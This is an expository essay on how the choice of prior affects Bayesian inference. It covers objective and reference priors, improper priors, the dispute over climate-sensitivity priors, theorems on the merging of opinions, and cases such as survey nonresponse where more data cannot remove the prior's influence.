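A prior fixed by a rule can give poor estimates when there are many unknowns. Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 separate effects, each with a normal error of variance 1, and uses a flat prior for each, which is also the prior the Jeffreys rule gives. Each individual posterior is sensible, a normal curve centred on the measurement. But if the researcher uses these posteriors to estimate the average squared effect, as a measure of how large the effects are overall, the estimate will be too high by about 2. Measurement error adds about 1 to the average squared measurement, and the spread of the posteriors adds another 1.

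If every true effect is zero, the posterior for the average squared effect is centred near 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The researcher would be practically certain that the average is well above zero, which is false. Berger and colleagues show that measuring more effects makes the posterior narrower without moving it to the true value. A normal prior with a variance of 1,000 for each effect looks more cautious but gives almost the same wrong answer.

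They also describe a table with 1,000 cells and only three observations, two in one cell and one in another. The Jeffreys prior is supposed to let the data dominate, but it adds half an observation to every cell, which gives it an effective sample size of 500 and outweighs the data. The two cells that contain all the observations have a combined probability of 4/503, or about 0.008.

Reference priors deal with such problems by depending on the quantity of interest. For any one cell of the table, the reference prior gives a sensible posterior. It has the effect of adding half an observation to that cell and half to all the others together. An analyst who did this for each cell would estimate probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375 for the two occupied cells and 0.125 for each of the 998 empty ones. These add up to about 126 instead of 1, because each estimate comes from a different prior and the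 priors are inconsistent with one another.

Berger and colleagues recommend adding one thousandth of an observation to each cell if a single prior is to serve them all. The occupied cells then get about 0.50 and 0.25, which is much more reasonable. But they concede that finding one prior for several quantities "is not a well-defined goal", and they explore three approaches. They know of no problem with several unknowns for which they would recommend the Jeffreys prior.

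### Improper priors

These rules often produce improper priors, which have an infinite area under them. For example, the Jeffreys prior for the mean of a normal distribution is flat over the whole number line. Multiplying such a prior by the likelihood usually gives a curve with a finite area, which the analyst can rescale into an ordinary posterior. The usual justification is that this posterior approximates the one that a flat prior over a very wide range would give.

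That approximation can hold for each possible data set and still mislead badly. Donald Fraser and colleagues invented a model in which θ is a positive whole number and the observation x is equally likely to be θ/2 (rounded down), 2θ or 2θ + 1. If x is 20, then θ must be 10, 40 or 41. A flat prior over all whole numbers makes these equally probable, so "40 or 41" has a probability of two thirds. Yet whatever θ is, x is θ/2 (rounded down) only one time in three, so someone who always bet on the two larger numbers would be right only a third of the time. Berger and colleagues require the approximation to hold on average over the data, which excludes the flat prior here. The prior 1/θ meets this requirement and gives the correct error rate.

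Improper priors can also produce marginalisation paradoxes, which Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described in 1973. Berger gives an example with the correlation between two normally distributed measurements. Under one widely recommended prior, the posterior for the true correlation depends on the data only through the sample correlation. The distribution of the sample correlation depends only on the true correlation. A second analyst told only the sample correlation should therefore be able to reach the same posterior from some prior on the true correlation, but no such prior exists. Proper priors cannot produce this kind of contradiction.

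Berger is not greatly troubled by the paradox, because the posterior in question has exactly the right error rate in repeated use, and a reference prior for the correlation avoids the problem. That reply will satisfy someone who judges priors by their error rates, but it is less help to anyone who adopted Bayesian methods because they were supposed to be coherent.

Improper priors fail in hypothesis tests. A flat prior with an infinite total has no definite height, so an analyst can multiply it by any constant, and the Bayes factor changes by the same factor. Cutting the prior off at some distant limit doesn't solve the problem, because the Bayes factor for no effect then grows in proportion to the limit. The same penalty on wide priors causes the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. Jeffreys used different, proper priors for testing, and Berger thinks an agreed convention is often the best objective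 Bayesians can offer for tests.

Cutting off the prior can hide a similar failure in estimation. If the full flat prior gives a posterior with infinite area, a truncated one gives an answer that depends on where the analyst cut it. Berger and colleagues argued in 2015 that improper priors are safer in this respect, because the computation usually fails to converge and the analyst can see that something is wrong. But this doesn't always happen. Cousins describes a method that physicists at the Tevatron collider commonly used to set upper limits. In 2002 Luc Demortier showed by hand that one of its integrals was infinite. Physicists had been evaluating it numerically without checking, and their limits depended on the cutoff in the software.

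### Choosing among the rules

An analyst who can choose the rule still has some choice of prior. Berger's list includes Jeffreys, reference and maximum-entropy priors, priors based on symmetry, and priors designed to give correct error rates. He calls inventing new criteria "a popular research pastime". He and Dongchu Sun compared the priors that statisticians had proposed for 21 quantities of interest in a model of two correlated normal measurements, which has five unknowns.

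Berger answers that one prior usually proves clearly best after enough study, and he promised a paper setting out unique recommendations. Kadane doubted that the recommendations would rest on a principle and suspected "the personal recommendation of a particular group of authors". He compared Berger's position to Ronald Fisher's defence of fiducial inference, an earlier attempt to get probabilities for parameters without priors. Faced with counterexamples, Fisher eventually accepted only the cases he had personally endorsed. The comparison is harsh, since anyone can check the error rates Berger relies on, but checking them means deciding which quantities matter most, and experts disagree about that for complicated models.

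A more ambitious rule, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, favours simple hypotheses by giving each computable hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit in the computer program needed to express it. Program length depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the universal Turing machine that runs the program, so choosing the machine is another way of choosing the prior. Switching machines changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, so with enough data the predictions agree. But that number can be arbitrarily large, and a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions with such a prior. It shows that for almost any fixed course of behaviour that earns some reward, there is a machine whose prior makes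 AIXI follow that course indefinitely, because the prior gives a high probability to disaster after any deviation. The agent then never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior.

### The case of climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have long disagreed about flat priors. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average temperature if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. It roughly equals the extra heating from the doubling divided by the feedback, which is the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. Sensitivity is therefore inversely proportional to the feedback, so a prior cannot be flat in both.

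A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the heating is 3.7 watts per square metre, and observations put the feedback at 1.2 watts per square metre per degree, with a normal standard error of 0.3. The same observations then give:

| Prior | Median sensitivity | 95 per cent upper limit | Probability above 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in the feedback | 3.1°C | 5.2°C | 3% |
| Flat in sensitivity, from 0 to 10°C | 3.6°C | 7.1°C | 10% |
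| Flat in sensitivity, from 0 to 20°C | 3.7°C | 8.5°C | 13% |

The median changes moderately, but the probability of extreme warming is about four times as high under the last prior as under the first. A prior flat from 0 to 20°C assigns a 70 per cent probability to sensitivities above 6°C. Observations of the feedback do little to correct this, because at high sensitivities a small change in the feedback corresponds to a large change in temperature.

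In *Constraining climate forecasts*, Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005) found that published estimates of climate sensitivity depended critically on assumptions about the prior. They proposed choosing the prior according to the purpose of the forecast. For twenty-first-century warming, this gave a range of 1.4 to 4.1°C, with a median of 2.4°C. With a flat prior on sensitivity, the upper end of their 5–95 per cent range was 11.6°C.

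That figure was too low. In 2014 Frame, Booth and colleagues published a corrected limit of 14.5°C after Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, found that they had confused a likelihood with a probability distribution. They maintained that their main conclusion, about the importance of the prior, still stood, and the correction does not weaken it.

Lewis raised a more basic objection in Climate Audit's *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014), arguing that a flat prior on sensitivity does not show what someone with no prior knowledge would learn from a study. A prior flat in the observed quantities gave an upper limit less than half as high. Frame and colleagues acknowledged that this alternative is close to the Jeffreys prior, but said the case for using that prior should be argued separately.

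James Annan and Julia Hargreaves criticised flat priors by asking what people could reasonably have believed about climate sensitivity. They called the flat prior's properties unacceptable in an abstract reproduced by Curry (2011) in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*. The results depend heavily on the prior's upper cutoff. Moving it from 10 to 20°C could more than double the expected cost of climate change, and researchers had used both values. With priors that Annan and Hargreaves considered reasonable, the 95 per cent limit for climate sensitivity was close to 4°C.

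Lewis wanted a better rule for choosing the prior, while Annan and Hargreaves preferred to rely on better judgement, but they all concluded that the flat prior had created much of the upper tail. This can happen without anyone rigging the analysis. A flat prior looked like the cautious choice, and few readers would have suspected that it made extreme warming more probable.

Some researchers estimated climate sensitivity by dividing one uncertain measurement by another, and believed that this avoided priors altogether. Annan and Hargreaves (2020) reinterpreted several such calculations in Bayesian terms and identified their implicit priors. Once a prior is explicit, other people can replace it and see how the estimate changes.

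A large community assessment led by Steven Sherwood did this in 2020, combining evidence from physical processes, the historical record and ancient climates. Its baseline used a flat prior on the feedback and gave a 5–95 per cent range for sensitivity of 2.3 to 4.7°C. In the robustness tests, which included a flat prior on sensitivity, the upper end rose by as much as a degree, to 5.7°C. Whether 10°C was a serious possibility no longer depended on the choice of scale.

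### Berger and Goldstein

Berger's case for objective priors is mostly practical. Scientists and regulators turn to statistics for impartial validation. In drug trials, most of the experts work for the company that makes the drug, so regulators have reason to distrust expert priors. Good expert priors are also expensive. Berger once worked on a fuel-economy study with roughly 3,000 unknowns. The team asked statistically trained engineers for priors, but those from different engineers almost never overlapped. The team used objective priors for most of the unknowns, including the most politically contentious ones.

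Goldstein, in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, replies that using an automatic prior means answering an easier question than the one people care about. In his example, Joan says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and Harry claims to foresee coin tosses. Each is right nine times out of ten, so with a flat prior each has a 0.994 probability of doing better than chance. Goldstein would believe Joan but not Harry because of what else we know about tea and clairvoyance, including the possibility that Harry is cheating. An analysis that leaves this out might suit someone who had no such background knowledge.

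Expert judgement can also be worth the effort of eliciting it. Goldstein's group modelled software testers' beliefs about where a program was likely to fail, and used the model to design eight tests that were together more efficient than the testers' original 233. The testers had plenty of experience to draw on and the tests could show whether they were right, whereas Berger's engineers had to give opinions about quantities for which there were no data.

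The difference that matters for the "loading the dice" objection is how each side handles disagreement. Goldstein would rely on sensitivity analysis and regard a claim as proven only if it convinces everyone with a reasonable prior, but that doesn't settle which priors are reasonable. Berger would use a standard prior, which means choosing one. Kadane adds that an analyst who admits to a personal prior has to defend it, whereas using the word "objective" can be a way to avoid giving reasons. Berger agrees that no analysis is truly objective, and keeps the word partly because it carries weight outside statistics, which is close to Kadane's complaint.

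Berger recommends running an objective analysis alongside a subjective one and, if the results differ, checking whether the difference comes from parts of the subjective prior that the analyst has good reason to trust.

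## How accumulating data reduce the influence of the prior

Berger and Goldstein disagree about how to choose a prior, but another common defence of Bayesian inference is that the choice matters less because people who start with different priors will come to agree if they see enough of the same data. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, quotes a 1963 article by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage, who thought this merging was "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". How much data is needed depends on the kind of question and on what counts as agreement.

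### Two definite hypotheses

Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule in odds form turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

Two people who accept the same likelihoods add the same number to their log odds, so the gap between their log odds stays the same. But the gap makes less difference to their probabilities as the evidence pushes both towards certainty. In Savage's urn example, each red draw triples the odds on the mostly red urn and each black draw divides them by three. Two people who start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 for that urn would move as follows.

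| Red draws minus black draws | Probability, starting from 0.5 | Probability, starting from 0.01 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.99998 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

In every row, the first person's odds are 99 times the second's. Their probabilities move further apart before they come together, because a few red draws are enough to convince the first person, who started undecided, but not the second, who started sceptical. A small study can therefore make a disagreement look worse even when a larger study would end it.

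### How many observations a sceptic needs

If H1 is true, each observation adds a certain amount to its log odds on average. This amount is the average information per observation, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

K = Σ P(x | H1) × log[P(x | H1) / P(x | H2)]

The sum runs over the possible results x of one observation. A sceptic therefore reaches even odds after about

n = log(prior odds against H1) / K

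observations. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on the biased coin by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. With natural logarithms, K is 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8, or about 0.020 nats per toss (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms).

| True share of heads | Prior odds against the biased coin | Tosses needed on average to reach even odds |
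|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 to 1 | 343 |
| 60% | 10^20 to 1 | 2,290 |
| 51% | 1,000 to 1 | 34,500 |

Going from odds of 1,000 to 1 to odds of 10^20 to 1 takes less than seven times as many tosses, because the evidence from each toss multiplies the odds. The information per toss is roughly proportional to the square of the coin's bias, so a coin with a tenth of the bias takes about a hundred times as many tosses to reach the same odds.

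Wagenmakers and colleagues also used odds of 10^20 to 1 against precognition to illustrate a sceptic's view. If people guess correctly 53.1 per cent of the time, each guess provides about 0.0019 nats of evidence, so it would take roughly 24,000 guesses to bring such a sceptic to even odds. This is consistent with the 2,000 participants that Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated would be needed, since each participant in Bem's experiment guessed the position of at least a dozen erotic pictures.

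These figures are averages, and individual runs of tosses vary widely. After 343 tosses of the 60 per cent coin, the sceptic who started at 1,000 to 1 has about a one in three chance of being more than a factor of 40 away from even odds, in one direction or the other. The sceptic needs about 800 tosses to have a 95 per cent chance of giving the biased coin at least even odds.

The formula also shows that, however much data there is, someone with a sufficiently sceptical prior will remain unconvinced. When the 1,000 to 1 sceptic reaches even odds, someone who started at a million to one against is still at 1,000 to 1 against. In the lecture printed by Savage and colleagues, Savage called the convergence "non-uniform" for this reason. He used the point against Ronald Fisher, who had argued that if the prior stops mattering in large samples, it should be possible to draw valid conclusions from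 the data alone. Savage thought this was a mistake, because people can still hold a wide range of opinions after seeing strong evidence.

### Stable estimation

For a continuous quantity, how hard someone is to persuade can depend on the whole shape of their prior rather than on a single prior probability, but precise data make most of that shape irrelevant. Savage called this "precise measurement" in London, and Edwards, Lindman and Savage renamed it the principle of stable estimation in 1963.

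Savage's example was weighing a potato. A person holding one would struggle to draw a prior curve for its weight, but could probably say that the curve changes by at most a few per cent over any 10-gram interval between 100 and 300 grams, and that it is nowhere more than, say, 1,000 times higher than at its lowest point in that range. The person then puts the potato on a balance whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 gram, and reads 174.3 grams. Savage argued that the posterior must be very close to a normal curve centred on 174.3 with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the rest of the prior looks like.

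The general argument requires three things:

1. The data strongly favour some region of values. If the area under the likelihood curve outside the region is α times the area inside it, α must be very small.
2. The prior is nearly flat inside the region, with a height between c and (1 + β)c for some small β.
3. The prior is nowhere higher than θc, where θ may be large but not so large that θα is appreciable.

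The prior multiplies the likelihood by at least c inside the region and by at most θc outside it. The posterior odds that the true value lies outside the region are therefore at most θα. Inside the region, the prior can change the relative weight of any two values by at most a factor of 1 + β.

For the potato, the region can be all weights within 5 grams of the reading. Only about six ten-millionths of the normal curve's area lies outside it. With θ equal to 1,000, the odds that the weight lies outside the region are at most about 0.0006. If β is 0.05, the posterior probability of any claim about the potato's weight is within about 0.013 of its probability under the normal curve. The probabilities of two people who both meet these conditions can differ by at most twice that, even if one would have guessed 120 grams and the other 280.

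This justifies flat priors better than ignorance does. Jeffreys treated the flat prior as correct for a person who knows nothing about the potato. Savage replied that nobody holds such an opinion, and that Jeffreys had presented a useful approximation as an exact conclusion. According to Savage, an analyst may use a flat prior after checking that the data are precise enough for other reasonable priors to give nearly the same answer. The check would fail for someone who had weighed what was probably the same potato the day before, because that person's prior would have a sharp peak.

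People who agree closely about probabilities may still disagree about what to do. Kadane and Chuang (1976), in *Stable Decision Problems*, extended the idea of stable estimation from opinions to decisions. They showed that a tiny change of opinion can have a large effect on a decision if the loss grows with the square of the error and the quantity can be any number. For instance, someone who accepts the normal curve for the potato but keeps a one in a thousand suspicion that it weighs a kilogram more should raise their best estimate by a gram, which is the standard deviation of the balance. Kadane and Chuang proved that small errors of opinion do little harm if the possible loss has an upper limit and varies continuously with the true value, uniformly across decisions.

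### The Bernstein-von Mises theorem

Stable estimation applies to data that someone already has, while the Bernstein-von Mises theorem describes what happens to the posterior as the sample grows. The theorem assumes that the model is correct, has a fixed number of unknowns and changes smoothly with them, and that the prior is continuous and above zero around the true value. The posterior then approaches a normal curve centred on the estimate that makes the data most probable. For a single unknown, the variance of the curve is 1/(n × I), where n is the number of observations and I is the Fisher information in one observation. Neither the centre nor the variance depends on the prior, so the posteriors from all priors that meet the condition approach the same curve.

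For a recovery rate p, the standard deviation of the posterior is therefore about √(p(1 − p)/n). It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, while the pull of the prior on the posterior mean shrinks with the sample size itself. If 70 per cent of patients recover, analysts who start with a flat prior and with Beta(2, 6) get these results:

| Patients | Difference between posterior means | Posterior standard deviation (flat prior) | Difference in standard deviations |
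|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.0016 | 0.010 | 0.16 |

The value in the last column determines how much the two posteriors overlap. It falls much more slowly than the difference between the means because both analysts are also becoming more certain. In the long run, reducing it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many patients.

Owhadi and Scovel note that the conditions for results of this kind are mild enough to suggest that the prior hardly matters once there is enough data. They add that convergence on the truth, which sounds like a concern for conventional statisticians, is equivalent to two Bayesians ending up with very similar predictions. A subjective Bayesian who avoids talking about true parameter values can therefore still use the idea of convergence.

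### The Blackwell-Dubins theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about agreement that does not require a model with parameters. It concerns two people who watch the same endless series of observations. Each starts with a probability distribution over all the ways the series might go, P for one person and Q for the other, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The theorem requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Zaffora Blando describes Q as at least as dogmatic as P, because the person with Q rules out everything the other person rules out, and perhaps more.

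Under this condition, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future shrinks to zero, with probability one according to Q. If each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, both people can be certain in advance that they will come to agree. Suppose one person thinks a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and the other thinks it could be anything from 0 to one half. Only the second person can be certain of agreement, because the first thinks the coin might favour heads, and the second will never accept that it does.

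QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with a full proof, builds it on the ratio between the two people's probabilities for what they have seen:

1. Let Zₙ be the probability that Q gave to the first n observations, divided by the probability that P gave to them. This is a Bayes factor that compares the two people instead of two hypotheses.
2. The person with distribution P expects no change in this ratio. The next observation x multiplies it by Q(x)/P(x), and averaging this over x with weights P(x) gives exactly 1. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.
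3. A martingale that cannot fall below zero settles down to some limit Z, with probability one. Absolute continuity ensures that Zₙ is always P's expected value of Z given the data so far, and that Z is above zero with probability one according to Q.
4. The total variation distance between the two forecasts equals E|Z − Zₙ| / (2Zₙ), where E is the average over possible futures under P, given the first n observations. As Zₙ settles, the top of this fraction goes to zero and the bottom approaches a positive number, so the distance goes to zero.

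In the fourth step, if the two people still disagreed about some future event, observing whether it happened would favour one of them and move the ratio. So once the ratio has almost stopped moving, they can't disagree much about future events.

The ratio does not have to settle at 1, so one person's prior may have predicted the data much better than the other's. This is why a Bayes factor can still depend on the prior after the estimates have converged. The distance between the forecasts does not have to shrink steadily either. In a small QuantEcon example with five possible outcomes, the distance starts at 0.20, rises to 0.23 on average under Q after the first observation, and falls to zero after the second.

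### Two people and a coin

QuantEcon also simulates two people with strong and opposite opinions about a coin. One has a Beta(1, 8) prior and expects heads about 11 per cent of the time, while the other has a Beta(8, 1) prior and expects heads about 89 per cent. The coin's actual chance of heads is 65 per cent. After 600 tosses, 64.3 per cent of which land heads, the first person puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 63.5 per cent and the second puts it at 64.7 per cent.

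The two people's posterior means still differ by about 0.01, which is more than half a standard deviation, because each posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.02. The total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen from 0.99 at the start to 0.23. The first person gives a probability of about 0.39 that more than 64.1 per cent of tosses will land heads in the long run, while the second gives about 0.62.

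For this coin, the total variation distance is close to 5.85/√n in large samples. The two people's predictions for the next toss come within 0.01 of each other after about 700 tosses, but the total variation distance takes about 13,700 tosses to fall to 0.05 and about 342,000 to fall to 0.01. Which figure matters depends on the decision. A person betting on the next toss can stop worrying about the prior after far fewer tosses than a person who has to decide whether the coin meets an exact specification.

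The agreement in this simulation follows from the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, which applies to a coin with a fixed chance of heads. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem does not cover this case because it holds only with probability one according to the people themselves, which allows exceptions at individual values of the chance of heads. Each person's prior is a smooth curve, so it gives zero probability to the value being exactly 0.65.

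To match the conditions of the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, QuantEcon ran a second simulation that drew the bias of each of 80 coins from the first person's prior. The average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and still 0.30 after 2,000. The two people were slowest to agree about coins that landed heads less than 0.4 per cent of the time, because the second person had considered such coins almost impossible and needed to see a great many tails to consider them plausible.

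### Theories and bets

In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a theorem about agreement on general theories as well as forecasts. It covers hypotheses stated in a formal language containing arithmetic and terms for observations, such as "all ravens are black" or "the share of heads settles below 0.65". They assumed that any two possible worlds differ in some fact that the observations would eventually reveal. As the observations come in, the probability a person gives to any such hypothesis then goes to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, with probability one according to that person's prior. Two people who rule out the same possibilities also come to agree on all the hypotheses in the language together. Like the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, this result does not determine how long agreement takes.

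Vovk (2023) removed the requirement that the two people rule out the same things. In *Convergence of opinions*, two forecasters announce probabilities for the entire future before each observation. A sceptic bets against each of them separately, at that forecaster's own odds. Vovk proved that, when each observation has a finite number of possible results, the sceptic has a betting strategy that guarantees that either the forecasts converge in total variation or the sceptic's capital grows without limit against at least one of the forecasters. This holds whatever process produces the data.

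For example, suppose one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the other always gives it 0.5. The sceptic can place bets that multiply the capital held against the first forecaster by 0.92 after heads and 1.12 after tails, and the capital held against the second by 1.10 after heads and 0.90 after tails. Each bet is fair by the probabilities of the forecaster it is placed against. But the product of the two capitals grows on every toss, by 1.2 per cent after heads and 0.8 per cent after tails. After 1,000 tosses, at least one of the capitals must be more than 50 times its original size.

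This means that an analyst with a rigged prior can't keep disagreeing with an honest colleague for ever unless one of them loses heavily to such a sceptic. Which one loses depends on the data. The theorem also sets no time limit, which Vovk considers a big disadvantage.

### The price of agreement

*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for the agreement that Blackwell and Dubins proved. Suppose P gives positive probability to every finite series of observations. If the forecasts from P come to match those from Q, with high probability according to Q, then Q must have been absolutely continuous with respect to P. A Bayesian who answers the objection by pointing to future data can therefore promise full agreement only among people who rule out the same events.

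We can often calculate how much data those people would need before anyone collects it. Suppose a critic puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 against a new treatment raising the recovery rate from 50 to 60 per cent. If the treatment does have that effect, the calculation is the same as for the biased coin. A trial needs 343 patients on average to bring the critic to even odds, and about 800 to have a 95 per cent chance of doing so. A trial of twenty patients would typically improve the odds by a factor of about 1.5, leaving the critic at nearly 700 to 1 against.

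## When more data do not remove the influence of the prior

The claim that analysts with different priors will eventually agree assumes that they rule out the same possibilities, that the data bear on the question, that the model does not have too many unknowns, and that there is time to collect enough observations. When one of these conditions fails, a prior can keep its influence however much data there is. An analyst who wants to load the dice therefore has a reason to look for such problems, but honest analysts run into them too.

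### Priors that rule out the truth

Suppose an analyst is convinced that a coin can't favour heads, and spreads the prior evenly over chances of heads from 0 to one half. The coin actually lands heads 65 per cent of the time, but the prior gives every value above one half a probability of zero, and updating on the tosses leaves it at zero. After 650 heads in 1,000 tosses, the analyst is 95 per cent sure that the chance of heads is between 0.495 and 0.5. The posterior has a standard deviation of 0.0017, compared with 0.015 under a flat prior from 0 to 1, so the wrong answer looks about nine times as precise as the right one.

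Assigning one thousandth of the prior probability to values above one half would have prevented this. With 65 per cent heads, a little over 100 tosses would raise the probability of those values to 50 per cent. A commenter in *Continuing the discussion on truncation, Bayesian convergence and testing of priors* (2015) suggests the same remedy for priors with a lower limit, but also defends hard limits as a convenience that the analyst can drop if they work badly. An analyst who drops a limit is choosing a new prior after seeing the data, and may be tempted to choose one that gives the result they want.

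Hard limits are common in applied work. For example, the climate researchers who used a flat prior from 0 to 10°C ruled out any higher sensitivity. A model can also contain zeros that people don't think of as part of the prior. An analyst who assumes normally distributed errors gives zero probability to every other shape, so the posterior concentrates on the normal curve closest to the true distribution. Box's check detects the more blatant mistakes, since 650 heads would be very surprising if the coin couldn't favour heads.

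The philosopher John Earman was sceptical of the merging theorems, partly because they assume that people already agree about what is impossible. Nielsen and Stewart point out that such agreement has little to do with how close two people's opinions are. If two people give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, their opinions may still be certain to merge. But if one gives it a probability of zero and the other gives it one in a million, the second person can no longer be certain that they will agree.

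People can't avoid the problem by ruling nothing out. A continuous quantity has too many possible values for each to have a positive probability, so everyone has to give some of them zero. Earman considered the idea that shared decisions about zero priors help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart object that this makes agreement true by definition, when it is an empirical question whether real scientists agree about what is impossible.

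### Priors built around the data

A prior can also mislead without ruling out the truth. Suppose someone gives half the prior to the hypothesis that a coin will land heads for exactly 100 tosses and tails ever after. The other half goes to an ordinary coin, with a flat prior on its chance of heads. The special hypothesis gives 100 heads in a row a probability of 1, while the ordinary coin gives them 1/101, the average of p^100 over all values of p. After 100 heads, the special hypothesis therefore has a probability of

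0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/101) = 101/102, or about 0.99

and this person is almost certain that the next toss will be tails. Someone who started with only the flat prior is equally certain that it will be heads.

Even with a prior probability of 1 per cent instead of one half, the special hypothesis would have roughly even odds after 100 heads. Box's check does not detect this, because 100 heads is the most probable result under either version of the prior.

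If toss 101 is heads, the special hypothesis is ruled out, but the same person could also have given some weight to "heads for 101 tosses, then tails", and so on. Whoever designs the prior can choose when its bad predictions occur, but can't make them continue for ever. A prior that gives half its weight to the ordinary coin gives N heads in a row a probability of at least 1/(2(N + 1)). Each time the person gives tails a probability of at least one half and then sees heads, the probability of the whole record falls by at least half. This can therefore happen at most ten times in a run of 1,000 heads.

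The example is similar to Nelson Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", so only the prior favours the ordinary hypothesis.

Few analysts would publish a prior this strange, but all analysts face a milder version of the problem when they extrapolate. A trial that follows patients for two years contains no direct evidence about the third year, so a forecast for that year depends on the analyst's prior probability that the benefit would wear off.

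### Quantities that the data cannot settle

Some quantities stay uncertain no matter how much data of the same kind arrives. Statisticians call them unidentified. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot gives the example of someone trying to work out a coin's denomination from a record of heads and tails. Pennies and quarters can produce the same record, so the person's opinion about the denomination never changes.

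Surveys raise a more serious version of the problem. Suppose researchers contact 1,000 people, 600 answer, and 360 of those say yes. If s is the share of the other 400 who would have said yes, the overall share is

0.36 + 0.4 × s

which could be anything from 0.36 to 0.76. The 600 answers contain no information about s unless the analyst assumes some connection between the people who answered and the people who did not. If the prior treats s as independent of everything else, the posterior for s is simply the prior. The table shows what happens if the researchers contact a million people and get the same proportions.

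| Prior on s | Estimated overall share | Standard deviation, 1,000 people contacted | Standard deviation, 1 million contacted | Probability of an overall majority for yes, 1 million contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Beta(10, 30) | 0.46 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| Beta(30, 10) | 0.66 | 0.030 | 0.027 | above 0.99 |
| Certain that s equals the share among those who answered | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.0006 | above 0.99 |

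Contacting a thousand times as many people hardly changes the first three rows. The last row is what researchers get if they ignore the people who did not answer. It is the most precise result and the only one that keeps getting much more precise, but all of that precision depends on an assumption that researchers can't test with the survey data.

In 2012 the econometricians Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide studied quantities that the data can only confine to a range. They showed that in large samples a Bayesian interval leaves out part of that range, whereas a conventional confidence interval extends slightly beyond the range. With a flat prior on s, for instance, the 95 per cent Bayesian interval for the overall share runs from 0.37 to 0.75. They recommended reporting the Bayesian interval together with the estimated range and information about the prior within that range.

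Eggen, van der Pas and van der Vaart (2023), in *Bayesian sensitivity analysis for a missing data model*, analyse the same problem for medical research. In HIV studies, for example, patients who drop out tend to do worse than those who stay. The paper describes the difference between the two groups with a sensitivity function. For a yes-or-no question, this can be a single number α, where the odds of a yes among people who did not answer are e^α times the odds among those who did. In the survey, the overall share of yes is 0.60 if α = 0, 0.50 if α = −1 and 0.68 if α = 1.

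For a fixed sensitivity function, the posterior for the average outcome provably approaches the same normal curve under two different ways of setting up the priors. If the sensitivity function has its own prior, the posterior becomes a weighted average of many such curves and does not shrink to a point as the sample grows. The weights are the prior on the sensitivity function in one set-up, but in the other they also depend on the observed outcomes, even though the analyst again assumes beforehand that the sensitivity function is independent of the other unknowns.

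If an analyst expects the whole population to be evenly split, but 60 per cent of the survey's respondents say yes, the analyst has reason to suspect that people who would say yes were more willing to answer. This conclusion about the people who did not answer comes from the prior on the population, although the analyst seems to have learned it from the data.

This failure is common because most surveys and long trials have missing answers. It also makes a rigged prior unusually hard to detect, since neither a larger sample nor Box's check can contradict it. The remedy is to collect different data. If interviewers tracked down a random 100 of the 400 nonrespondents and got answers from all of them, s could be estimated like any other proportion, and the prior on it would lose influence as such data accumulated.

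### Infinitely many unknowns

A prior can lead to the wrong answer when there are infinitely many unknowns, even if the data bear on all of them. In 1963 David Freedman proved that when each observation has a finite number of possible results, as with a die, a prior leads to the truth if it gives some probability to every neighbourhood, however small, of the true values. Belot explains in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) that this guarantee covers each possible truth separately.

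Freedman also showed that the guarantee fails if the result can be any whole number, since there are then infinitely many probabilities to learn. For any two hypotheses about those probabilities, there is a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the first but makes a person more and more certain of the second, even when the first is true. This can happen when hypotheses close to the truth fit the common results well but rule out some rare ones. As the sample grows, rarer results turn up and eliminate more of these hypotheses, and those that remain started with so little prior probability that their better fit to the data does not make up for it.

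Two years later, Freedman showed that such failures are typical in a topological sense. In this sense, most priors give some probability to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis, yet their posteriors converge on the truth only for a negligible set of hypotheses. But this result concerns the space of all possible priors, and statisticians do not choose priors from it at random.

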